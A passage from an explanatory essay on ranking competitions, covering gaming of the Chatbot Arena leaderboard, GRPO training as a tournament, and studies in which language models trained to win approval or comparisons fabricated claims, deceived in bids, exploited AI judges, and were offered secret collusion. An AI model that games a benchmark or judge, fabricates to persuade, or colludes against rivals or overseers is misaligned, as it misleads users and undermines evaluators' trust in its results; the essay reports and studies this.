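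The operators objected to this in *Feedback on Figure 7*, arguing that a leaderboard should help developers find their best model and that only the part of the gain due to luck is bias. They estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 30 points. After 3,000 votes each, the top scorer's rating would be about 47 points above the group's average, and about 45 of those points would reflect a real preference among Arena's voters rather than chance. That preference doesn't show that the variant is better in other ways, and a rival that enters a single model doesn't get to choose among ten.

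Collecting new votes also reduces the effect of luck on a model's score. If luck adds 14 points to a model's score over its first 3,000 votes, another 2,000 votes would reduce that excess to about 9, provided that Arena pools old and new votes. The model's rank on the day of release would still be too high.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. In March 2024, LMSYS, the research group then running the site, had published rules that let developers test an unreleased model anonymously and withdraw it (LMSYS, 2024). In 2025 the operators promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear. They said large companies entered more variants because they developed more models.

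In their first reply, the operators emphasized that they published only the score of the model a developer released. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed by this answer. He pointed out that a developer could submit dozens of models and reveal only the best score, which rewards gaming and hides useful information about the other attempts.

Hidden variants inflate scores less on leaderboards that use the same questions for every model. Identical models would get much the same score there, but on Arena their scores can differ because they face different voters and requests. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) considers related models that tend to make the same mistakes. In its main example, testing 27 such variants inflates the best score only as much as testing 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the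 variants are.

### Tuning to voters' tastes

A developer can also train a model to appeal to Arena's voters. This is effort diversion if it makes the model more popular on Arena without making it more useful elsewhere. It is not falsification, because more votes would confirm the resulting rating.

Data from Arena helps developers do this, but Singh and colleagues found that it was unevenly distributed. They estimated that 61.4% of the data went to developers of proprietary models, including 20.4% to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Private variants brought in extra data, and Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while no model from Reka, a small startup, appeared in more than 3.3%. The operators replied that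 they showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

Past requests help a developer prepare for future ones. In one sample from December 2024, 7.3% of the requests appeared again word for word in January. To measure the possible advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with another AI model as the judge.

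| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard uses no human voters, so the result does not show what would happen on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results closely match Arena's rankings. But a model trained on Arena data might gain less with human voters, even if the two rankings match across existing models.

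In the best-known case of tuning, a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on the leaderboard in April 2025, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had released a different version to the public. In its fine print, Meta described the Arena entry as an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality", The Verge reported in *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

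Two days after the release, the operators published a statement, part of which Willison reproduced. They wrote that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to suit human preferences. They released the results of more than 2,000 contests and added the public version to the leaderboard. Users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the experimental one. Neowin reported that the public version ranked below rivals that were already months old, and that a Meta executive denied accusations of manipulating Llama 4's benchmark results.

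Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in remarks that Willison quotes that it had been "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" that could rank near the top, but that the released model had no such tuning and so ranked lower. He argued that many benchmarks are easy to game and often test things that ordinary users of Meta's products do not do.

The experimental model's rating was probably accurate, since voters did prefer its answers. But many people mistook it for the rating of the public model, which did not have the same tuning. The effect was close to falsification, although Meta had disclosed the difference. Meta may also have chosen this version because it scored best among the private variants, but nobody outside the company can check without those variants' scores.

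Arena's operators accept some tuning. LMArena called it "a positive thing" when testing helps developers suit millions of people's preferences. But they have also tried to keep some preferences from affecting the ratings. In August 2024 LMSYS introduced "style control", which estimates how much an answer's length, headings, bold text and lists influence votes, and adjusts the ratings accordingly. That version did not adjust for tone or emoji.

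### Rigged votes and near ties

Casting dishonest votes is falsification, unlike tuning. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to test the effect and found that adding a few hundred dishonest ones could improve a model's rank.

Fleisig and colleagues tried several kinds of manipulation on a dataset of about 100,000 votes and 55 models. Each could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining them could raise a model by up to 45. Moving up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes, and larger gains took more.

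They trace the problem to the Borda count, a voting rule that Bradley–Terry ratings implicitly follow. Under this rule, a candidate's rank depends partly on which other candidates are running. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) studies a related problem, in which developers benefit from entering copies of their own models.

These results show what manipulation could achieve on stored data, not that any developer has rigged votes. Manipulation may be harder on the live site, where the operators filter out suspicious votes.

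The order at the top can change even if nobody cheats. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing very few votes can change the leading models on Chatbot Arena and on similar leaderboards for images, web design and search. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones. Reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine was enough to replace the top model, but changing 30 votes at random barely affected the overall ranking. Giving the new model a statistically clear lead required about 13 times as many changes on average across the datasets they studied.

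A few votes can have this effect because the leading models are almost tied, which is also when a little extra effort or cheating helps most. Near ties are also common on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed test questions. Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models there and found that the higher-ranked model had a statistically significant lead in only three, even before adjusting for hidden variants.

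Arena now shows each model's rank with a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst place consistent with the margins of error. If one model's spread runs from second to fifth and another's from fourth to seventh, Arena treats them as tied.

### What the operators changed

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the main changes its operators made after *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In July 2025 they tightened two filters. One targets repeated requests and removes about 10% of votes, and the other targets requests meant to reveal a model's identity and removes less than 4%. They also gave less weight to contests between models that appear often. In September they began discarding votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

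That month the operators also began marking a score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until the model has received enough new votes, but the rule does not specify how many. The operators had first proposed a narrower rule, which would have applied the mark only when more than ten models were in testing at once and removed it after 2,000 new votes.

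The next table compares the five main recommendations from Singh and colleagues with the rules in force in October 2026, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Developers may withdraw private tests, and the leaderboard lists only models available to the public |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated limit except Arena's capacity |
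| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| Disclose which models Arena has retired | Arena keeps a public list |

A developer can therefore still test many variants and release the one that scores best. Readers can see from the "preliminary" mark that the score may change, but not how many variants the developer tried.

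The rules address the Llama 4 problem most directly for models that join the leaderboard before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the Arena version is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The April version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for a public model's Arena entry. The October rules don't mention this option.

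Outsiders may now have less data for checking the rankings. In 2025, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year. In the 2026 rules, LMArena promises only "a fraction of the data collected", and it is unclear whether the earlier promise still holds.

Arena's operators continue to find biases in the votes. In May 2026 they began counting votes from comparisons that Arena inserts into ordinary conversations with a single model. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The operators now adjust the ratings for both biases.

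Arena has also started to rank models on measures other than votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signs of success or failure in people's work with AI agents, such as file downloads and repeated attempts. In October, Arena added an "Alignment Index" based on failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

These measures can reward the wrong thing too. One Agent Arena score gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit and one that got everything right the first time earned none. The operators changed the formula in September 2026.

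## What happens when language models are trained to win comparisons?

Leaderboards rank finished models, but developers also use comparisons during training, where a judge's assessment of several attempts at the same request directly changes the model. Only some of these comparisons are tournaments, depending on what decides an attempt's reward.

| Training method | What decides the reward | Type of reward |
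|---|---|---|
| Keep the attempt the judge prefers, discard the others | Whether it beats the other attempts | Tournament |
| Score each attempt separately, then subtract the group's average | Its own score | Piece rate |
| Subtract the group's average from scores that depend on the other attempts | Its lead over the others | Tournament |
| Rank the attempts in a knockout | Its final place | Tournament |
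| Compare each attempt with a set answer from another model | Whether it beats that answer | Fixed target |
| Copy the highest-rated versions in a pool of models | Its place in the pool | Tournament |

### Scores, averages and ranks

The simplest method is rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on the winning outputs. For example, a model writes two sales pitches, an audience picks one, and the developer trains the model to imitate it. A narrow win counts as much as an easy one, as in Lazear and Rosen's tournament model.

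Group-relative methods also use the size of the gaps between scores. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several attempts at the same request and compares each score with the group's. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the formulas for two versions. One subtracts the group's average score, and the other also divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the results of both for four attempts that score 9, 7, 6 and 2 out of 10, along with a version that uses only their ranks. Training makes attempts with positive numbers more likely and those with negative numbers less likely.

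| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Score minus average (6) | +3 | +1 | 0 | −4 |
| Also divided by standard deviation (2.55) | +1.18 | +0.39 | 0 | −1.57 |
| Ranks only, on the same scale | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

If the judge scores each attempt separately, subtracting the average produces a piece rate with the common shock removed. It mainly removes noise, such as an easy request that raises all four scores. A's number still depends on the other attempts, as it would in a tournament. If D had scored 6, the average would have been 7 and A's number would have fallen from +3 to +2, although A was no worse. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, explain why this makes no difference on average. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so adding the same amount to every answer's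 reward cannot make them all more likely. The other attempts' scores don't depend on what A contains, so over many groups they act like such a uniform change.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each group counts. If the scores had been 8.3, 8.1, 8.0 and 7.6, the gaps would have been a tenth as large, but the third row of the table would have been identical. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that attempts become more alike as a model improves, until the judge's random errors are about as large as the real differences. The division then magnifies those errors.

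Ranking differs most from scoring when every attempt is good enough. If four attempts all pass a test and score 1, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing more from that request. A ranking still has a first and a last place, so it keeps pushing the model towards whatever separates the attempts, which could be a shorter solution or just a more confident tone.

### When attempts become rivals

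Some developers reward attempts for being different from one another, to stop a model giving everyone the same answer. Each attempt's reward then depends on the rest of its group, and Gao and colleagues prove that subtracting the average creates a true tournament. With K attempts in a group, training favours an attempt according to

its own reward − 1/(K − 1) × its effect on the other attempts' total reward

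When training compares two attempts, an attempt benefits as much from a drop in the other's reward as from an equal rise in its own. This is the same incentive that drives sabotage in promotion tournaments, although here one attempt cannot tamper with the other.

Suppose two answers both have a quality of 0.8, and the reward triples if they differ. Two different answers get 2.4 each, and two identical ones get 0.8 each. Either way, each answer's reward equals its group's average, so the bonus for being different has no effect.

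Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as the people of a given country. With two attempts per question, GRPO made the model give the majority's answer almost every time, and its squared error against the real proportions rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Groups of four or eight attempts brought the error down only to 0.18. A corrected method, which credits each attempt with what it adds to the group, reduced the error to 0.08 with two attempts.

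Models were also trained on open-ended requests. When each was asked ten times for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO answered 23 on seven of the tries, while the model trained with the corrected method gave six different primes.

Training can also divide a fixed total reward among a group of attempts, however good they are, for example by giving each attempt a reward equal to the fraction of its rivals that it beats. Any improvement in quality is then a by-product of competition between attempts, much as economic growth was a by-product of competition between Chinese officials in Zhou's account.

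### Knockouts, outside opponents and breeding

ArenaRL, a method from Zhang and colleagues, runs an explicit tournament for tasks with no single right answer, such as planning a trip. With eight attempts per request, the judge first compares seven of them with the eighth, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely next word. The results decide the seeding for a knockout, so that the best attempts do not meet early. The final places become evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the winner to 0 for last place. The tournament takes 14 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28, and models trained either way performed almost equally well.

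On travel planning, AI judges preferred the tournament-trained model's answer to a reference answer in 41.8% of cases that were not ties, compared with 16.4% for a model trained with GRPO on separate scores. On research reports, the tournament-trained model also did better on factual accuracy, which an AI judge assessed by choosing between two reports rather than by counting false statements. Ranking may not explain the whole difference, because the tournament judge also saw each attempt's reasoning and tool use, while the judge that gave separate scores assessed only the final answer.

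*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) instead compared each attempt with a stored answer from another model. An attempt that beats this answer earns 1 however the other attempts do, so the target is fixed even though the model has to win a comparison. The target does rise during training, though, because the system picks opponents with ratings close to the model's own. After 500 training steps, the model won 51.2% of comparisons on a standard test, against 49.0% for a model trained on absolute scores. Models trained against only one of the system's three opponents won between 46.5% and 51.2%. The two kinds of training also used different judges, so these small differences are weak evidence about the effect of comparison itself. To guard against one form of gaming, *Elo-Evolve* gave no reward to an answer more than 300 words longer than its opponent's.

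Other methods combine a fixed target with a ranking. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes coding agents whose attempts pass or fail a test. The model ranks the passing attempts by how efficient and well targeted they are, and a failing attempt can never rank above a passing one. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) ranks only the attempts with correct answers. When the judging was repeated four times, ranking produced rewards with 37.6% lower variance than scoring each attempt separately. This supports Lazear and Rosen's argument that it can be easier to see who did better than to measure how well each did.

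Population-based training applies selection to whole models. A developer trains several versions side by side, replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest, changes the copies slightly and repeats. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) describes a similar system for AI agents. Each new agent competes with its parent and three others from the pool, another model judges the results, and the agents' ratings determine which become parents.

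Agents that beat the others in such a pool may not do better against opponents from outside it. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents to play a card game against one another, then tested the 20 finalists against two language models. An agent's rank among the finalists did not predict how well it did against the language models (correlation −0.12). The three agents that did best against them had finished 16th, 17th and 20th. In some trios of agents, the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, so no ranking could put all three in the right order.

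### Moloch's Bargain

Most of these researchers wanted to know whether comparison makes a model better. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, asked whether it also makes a model less honest. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks:

- writing sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods;
- writing campaign statements from politicians' biographies;
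- writing social media posts from news articles.

The models had instructions to stay faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 training items and 1,024 test items. For every training item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people who each chose one. These people were characters from a dialogue dataset, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They saw only the messages, so they could not check them against the source.

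El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model on the majority's choice and the reasoning that had led to it. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

GPT-4o then checked the test messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged, and how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded 50%. In the last column, the first figure is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

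| Harmful content | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Win-rate gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 0.1 / 0.5 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | 6.3 / 5.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 2.4 / 3.0 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 4.2 / 4.9 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 2.4 / 3.0 |
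| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | 4.2 / 4.9 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 5.4 / 7.5 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | 2.8 / 2.4 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 5.4 / 7.5 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 2.8 / 2.4 |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten rows. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell by up to 29%.

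El and Zou emphasize relative increases, which can make small changes look large. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The largest relative increase, 189% for Qwen's social media disinformation, meant that about three more posts in every hundred contained disinformation.

The paper's margins of error come from running GPT-4o's check three times, so they measure the checker's consistency but not how much the results depend on the sample of messages. A rough calculation that treats messages as independent suggests that Qwen's rise in social media disinformation is clearly larger than chance would produce. Each of the other increases could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for so many changes in the same direction. Llama's fall in disinformation is borderline.

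Success and harm rose together less consistently than the paper's abstract suggests. Llama's sales pitches gained about six points in win rate with hardly any increase in misrepresentation, while Qwen's had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation and almost no gain in sales. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

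"Disinformation" also had a narrow meaning. GPT-4o flagged any number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source, so an invented quotation would not count. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. The check for misrepresentation in sales was broader and flagged, for instance, a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

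El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. The trained models again won more often, but the harm was less consistent. Averaged over both models and both training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Social media disinformation rose by 9% on average, but only because it rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback; it fell in the other three cases.

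In a survey, human participants compared sales pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), a gain of about six points that closely matches the simulated one. The reported significance test overstates the certainty because it treats the 925 choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people. The survey shows that the training made the pitches more appealing, but it does not show that false claims were the reason.

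Simulated audiences may reward some tactics too much. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), simulated customers kept considering an offer after 75.2% of sales pitches, compared with 45.3% for real customers. Simulated customers also resisted less often when the seller pushed to close the sale. A model trained on such an audience could learn pressure tactics that would fail with real people.

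### Ranking or approval?

El and Zou did not train any model on absolute scores. The audience always chose between two messages, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of seeking approval. A model might learn to invent details just as quickly if each customer scored every pitch out of ten.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* that rivals are not necessary. They trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to detect. Another model played the juror and reported after each of three rounds how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

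The training used GRPO, but each attempt's reward depended only on its own conversation with the juror, so the reward was a piece rate. Over 100 steps, fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six with a juror who initially put the chance of conviction at 10%. By the end, nearly 100% of trials with this juror contained false information, compared with 73% of trials with a juror who started at 50%.

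Fabrication and logical argument were both among the tactics most strongly associated with changing the juror's mind, and the reward did not distinguish between them.

The increase was much larger than in Moloch's Bargain, but this does not mean that a piece rate is worse than a tournament, because the tasks, the amount of training and the definitions of a false claim all differed.

An appendix to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) more directly compares training on separate judgements with training on comparisons. A judge either assessed one solution at a time or saw two, in which case the one it preferred received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. The model trained on comparisons learned to exploit the judge faster than one trained with the same number of separate judgements, although the researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge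 harder to fool. Comparison taught the model the judge's preferences more efficiently, including preferences unrelated to correctness. The researchers call this experiment preliminary and did not study the solutions in detail.

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports that training on comparisons instead reduced such exploitation. But there the judge compared each answer with a correct reference answer, not with another attempt. The two results are compatible if the benefit comes from the reference answer, which gives the judge something reliable to check against.

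Rewarding success does not always increase deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an agent with a business incentive deceived in 51% of cases. Further training that rewarded business results raised this rate by at most 8 percentage points, which was not a statistically clear change. Longer or stronger training might have had more effect.

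In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), two AI agents bid against each other for a contract and then rewrote their own instructions based on the result. When the instructions allowed deception, a Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after one revision, and its bids contained more false claims. But even before any revision, and with no mention of deception in the instructions, at least 84% of single-round bids contained a falsehood, which left little room for that share to rise. *Evolving Deception* also did not test agents that learned without a rival.

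There is therefore fairly strong evidence that training for approval can increase false claims. Ranking plausibly makes the problem worse, because it magnifies small differences and never stops rewarding them, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one preliminary experiment.

### How trained models differ from officials

Training can make a model's false claims more common even if the model neither knows they are false nor hopes to gain from them. A Chinese official who falsifies a figure normally does both. Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from their prosecutor models at three stages of training and asked the model from each stage whether the claims were true. Models from later stages were worse at recognizing the same fabrications. All of them made more mistakes when asked during a trial than when asked separately.

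So some of the fabrication was probably error rather than deliberate deception. But when Wei and colleagues trained the models to identify fabricated claims almost perfectly, the models still used about as many misleading or coercive tactics per trial as before.

This weakens the analogy with deterrence. A mayor who has never been caught may still report honestly for fear of an audit. Training can reduce fabrication in a model with no foresight, but only if attempts containing fabrications actually receive lower rewards.

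Behavior learned in a competition can also persist outside it. In the river study, officials' special treatment of factories upstream of monitors largely disappeared once the officials were too old for promotion. Ending the competition does not undo a model's learned behavior, because training has already changed its parameters. Wei and colleagues' models also fabricated more when trying to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice, although they had not been trained on either task.

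Selection is faster and more exact with AI models than with officials because a developer can copy the winner. A province that promotes a successful mayor gets one new leader, and the city's next mayor may govern quite differently. A developer can use the same winning model in thousands of places at once, and every copy will have the same faults.

Developers also have much better ways to find those faults. Researchers who study officials must separate a mayor's contribution from the city's luck, but a developer can save a model before training, give the old and new versions the same 1,024 tasks, and compare the results. Automatic checks can cover every answer, whereas China's birth figures faced only occasional audits. But in El and Zou's validation sample, the automatic checker, GPT-4o, missed four of the ten messages that people judged to encourage unsafe behaviour.

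Researchers can also repeat training under different rules. One training run in Moloch's Bargain took one to two hours on a single graphics processor, and the whole study took about 75 hours. Researchers could train the same model twice, with the same audience choosing between messages in one run and scoring each message separately in the other. They couldn't do the same with officials, because the same people would have to govern the same cities twice.

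## When do ranked competitors collude?

Contestants in a tournament can all save effort by agreeing to compete less. If every mayor in a province does a little less, the ranking stays the same and the province still promotes someone. Under a piece rate, a contestant who eases off loses pay whatever the others do. In *The Trouble with Tournaments*, Dye (1984) listed collusion as one of four weaknesses of using tournaments to motivate workers. Zhou Li-An included the absence of collusion in his five conditions for a promotion tournament.

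### The temptation to break an agreement

In the earlier example, two contestants competed for a prize of 10, and the loser got nothing. Each chose an effort of 1.41, which cost about 1. Suppose now that each can choose only that effort or none. The table shows their average gains after the cost of effort, with A's first.

| | B eases off | B works |
|---|---|---|
| **A eases off** | 5.0 and 5.0 | 3.1 and 5.9 |
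| **A works** | 5.9 and 3.1 | 4.0 and 4.0 |

Two evenly matched competitors, A and B, each win half the time whether both work or both ease off, so both gain if they agree to ease off. But if B keeps the agreement, A can gain more by working and winning 69% of the time. If B breaks it, A also does better by working. The same is true for B, so in a single contest both work. Kräkel (2003) reaches the same conclusion for larger groups in *Splitting Leagues*, so something outside the contest has to sustain an agreement.

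Repetition can do this. Suppose that each contestant eases off until the other breaks the agreement, and competes in every contest after that. Breaking it then brings a gain of 0.92 once and a loss of 0.99 in every later contest. If p is the chance that another contest follows each one, the expected number of later contests is p/(1 − p), and the agreement holds if

0.99 × p/(1 − p) ≥ 0.92

This requires p to be at least about 48%. Workers who compete for a bonus every month easily meet this condition. Officials competing for promotion may not, because the winner leaves the group.

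Contestants must also be able to tell whether a rival has kept the agreement. The result alone is weak evidence, since a rival wins 50% of the time when keeping the agreement and 69% when secretly working. Contestants can solve this problem by watching one another. However, Goizueta Business School's *Tournament strategies* describes two experiments by Lynn Hannan, Kristy Towry and Yue Zhang in which mutual observation could lead either to collusion or to harder competition.

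Small groups usually find it easier to collude. According to Kräkel, this is because their members trust one another more, can negotiate more easily and are less tempted to leave punishing cheats to somebody else. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise* (Boudreau and Shunda, 2015) reports an exception. Under its formula, with a prize of 100 and a fixed amount of noise, collusion can last only if the chance of another contest is at least 58% for two contestants, 84% for ten and 91% for forty, but the threshold falls to 70% for a hundred. In a group that large, luck matters so much that a contestant gains little by breaking the agreement.

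Boudreau and Shunda also found that more noise makes collusion easier and a larger prize makes it harder. These results depend on how the model represents luck. In an earlier model by Shaffer and Shogren, more noise makes collusion harder and the size of the prize has no effect. In the example above, doubling the noise raises the required chance only slightly, from 48% to 50%. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether narrowing the prize spread would discourage collusion.

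Side payments can sustain collusion even when competitors meet only once. If the prize is 10 and the winner reliably gives the loser 5, both end up with 5 whoever wins, so neither has a reason to work. Two officials cannot split a promotion, but the winner may be able to repay the loser later.

Collusion also makes prizes less worthwhile for the evaluator. In Kräkel's model, if the contestants manage to collude half the time, the best prize for the evaluator to offer is a quarter as large as it would be without collusion.

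### Fruit pickers who held back

*Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) reports that workers on a British fruit farm held back when their pay depended on how they compared with one another. In the first half of the 2002 peak season, the farm adjusted the pay per kilogram so that the average worker earned a set hourly wage.

If that wage is £5 an hour and the average worker picks 10 kilograms an hour, the farm pays 50 pence a kilogram. A worker who picks 12 kilograms while the average stays at about 10 earns £6. If everyone picks 12, the rate falls to about 42 pence and everyone still earns £5. The scheme was not strictly a tournament, because the size of a worker's lead mattered as well as rank, but each worker's effort still reduced everyone else's pay.

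After 54 days of picking, the managers switched without notice to a piece rate that they set each morning and did not revise. The average worker then picked at least 50% more per hour, and the quality of picking did not fall.

Bandiera and colleagues compared the same 142 workers before and after the change of scheme, doing the same job under the same managers. All the workers switched on the same date, so something else mid-season could have contributed to the result. But the result held when the researchers adjusted for changes in the fields, the workers and the farm as a whole.

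The 2004 version, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul's *Relative and Absolute Incentives*, tests whether purely selfish workers would have behaved this way. Such workers would have held back slightly under relative pay, because a worker who picks more also lowers their own rate, but with 40 identical workers this would reduce effort by only about 1%. Fully cooperative workers would have picked even less than the real workers did. The real workers behaved as if they gave their own earnings about twice as much weight as everyone else's.

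Workers also held back more when more of their friends were in the same field, especially in small groups. The number of friends made no difference under the piece rate. The published version also reports that workers held back only when they could monitor one another, which is evidence against pure kindness as the explanation. These workers lived on the farm and met the same people day after day, so they had the repeated contact and mutual observation that collusion requires in theory.

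The managers originally chose relative pay so that shocks common to all workers, such as bad weather and poor field conditions, would not affect pay. They abandoned it because they thought productivity was too low.

### When superiors collude with subordinates

In China, the sociologist Xueguang Zhou (2010), in *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China*, describes collusion between adjacent tiers of government rather than between rivals. (He is not Zhou Li-An, who proposed the tournament hypothesis.)

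A township official told him how this worked in birth control inspections. When the province sent inspectors, city, county and township officials cooperated to make sure the inspectors found no problems. When the city sent inspectors, the county and township cooperated against the city. County officials could help a township pass an inspection one day and inspect the same township the next.

Xueguang Zhou also describes a case in which national safety inspectors ordered a township to close its small coal mines. The mines reopened the day after the inspectors left, and officials from the township up to the city denied it.

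He traces this cooperation partly to rules meant to prevent failure. Under "joint responsibility", a serious problem leads to punishment for the official in charge, the local leader and officials in the supervising agency. Under the "one-item veto", failure in birth control cancels a local government's achievements in everything else. A county leader who exposes a township's failure may therefore be punished too.

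Unlike A and B, who could each gain by betraying the other, a township leader and a county leader who share the blame for a failed inspection have no reason to break ranks. If each would lose 10 for failing, both avoid that loss by hiding the failure, and neither gains by revealing it. They don't need repeated contests or side payments to sustain their agreement, although a long working relationship makes it easier.

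Stronger incentives can discourage collusion between rivals but encourage it between a superior and a subordinate. In Boudreau and Shunda's model, a larger prize gives a rival more reason to break an agreement. A superior and a subordinate who share a penalty, however, have more reason to keep their agreement as the penalty grows. Xueguang Zhou argues that when incentives don't match an organization's goals, strengthening them produces more collusion, especially if the targets are unrealistic and meeting them is harder than satisfying the inspectors.

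When rivals agree to ease off, their results get worse, but the evaluator can still measure those results accurately. A superior who protects subordinates does a different kind of damage, because poor results pass as good ones and the tiers above receive false information. The superior may still know which subordinate performed best and promote that person, but has a reason to hide poor results from the tiers above. A county leader, for example, evaluates the townships but also competes against other county leaders, and so wants the whole county to look successful.

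Such cooperation is also far more open than price-fixing between firms. It takes place within the normal chain of command, and officials often consider it legitimate because national policies do not fit every place. In one village, officials used money from a land conservation programme to pay debts from a road that the government had told them to build. The transfer broke the rules, but it let the village carry out another official task. Xueguang Zhou writes that whether superiors call such behaviour flexible or corrupt depends largely on whether they choose to tolerate it.

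*Collusion among Local Governments* (Zhou, 2022), a later chapter, adds that officials also form these alliances to produce achievements that will satisfy higher authorities. The evidence, mainly from fieldwork, interviews and press reports, convincingly explains why adjacent tiers of government cooperate. It does not provide an estimate of how often they do or how much joint responsibility adds to their cooperation.

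### AI agents offered a secret alliance

Two 2026 studies tested whether competing AI agents collude. In both, some contestants could cooperate against the others, rather than all reducing their effort together.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) uses two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and say what they are. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and the loser of a challenge risks elimination. In Cleanup, players compete to collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river.

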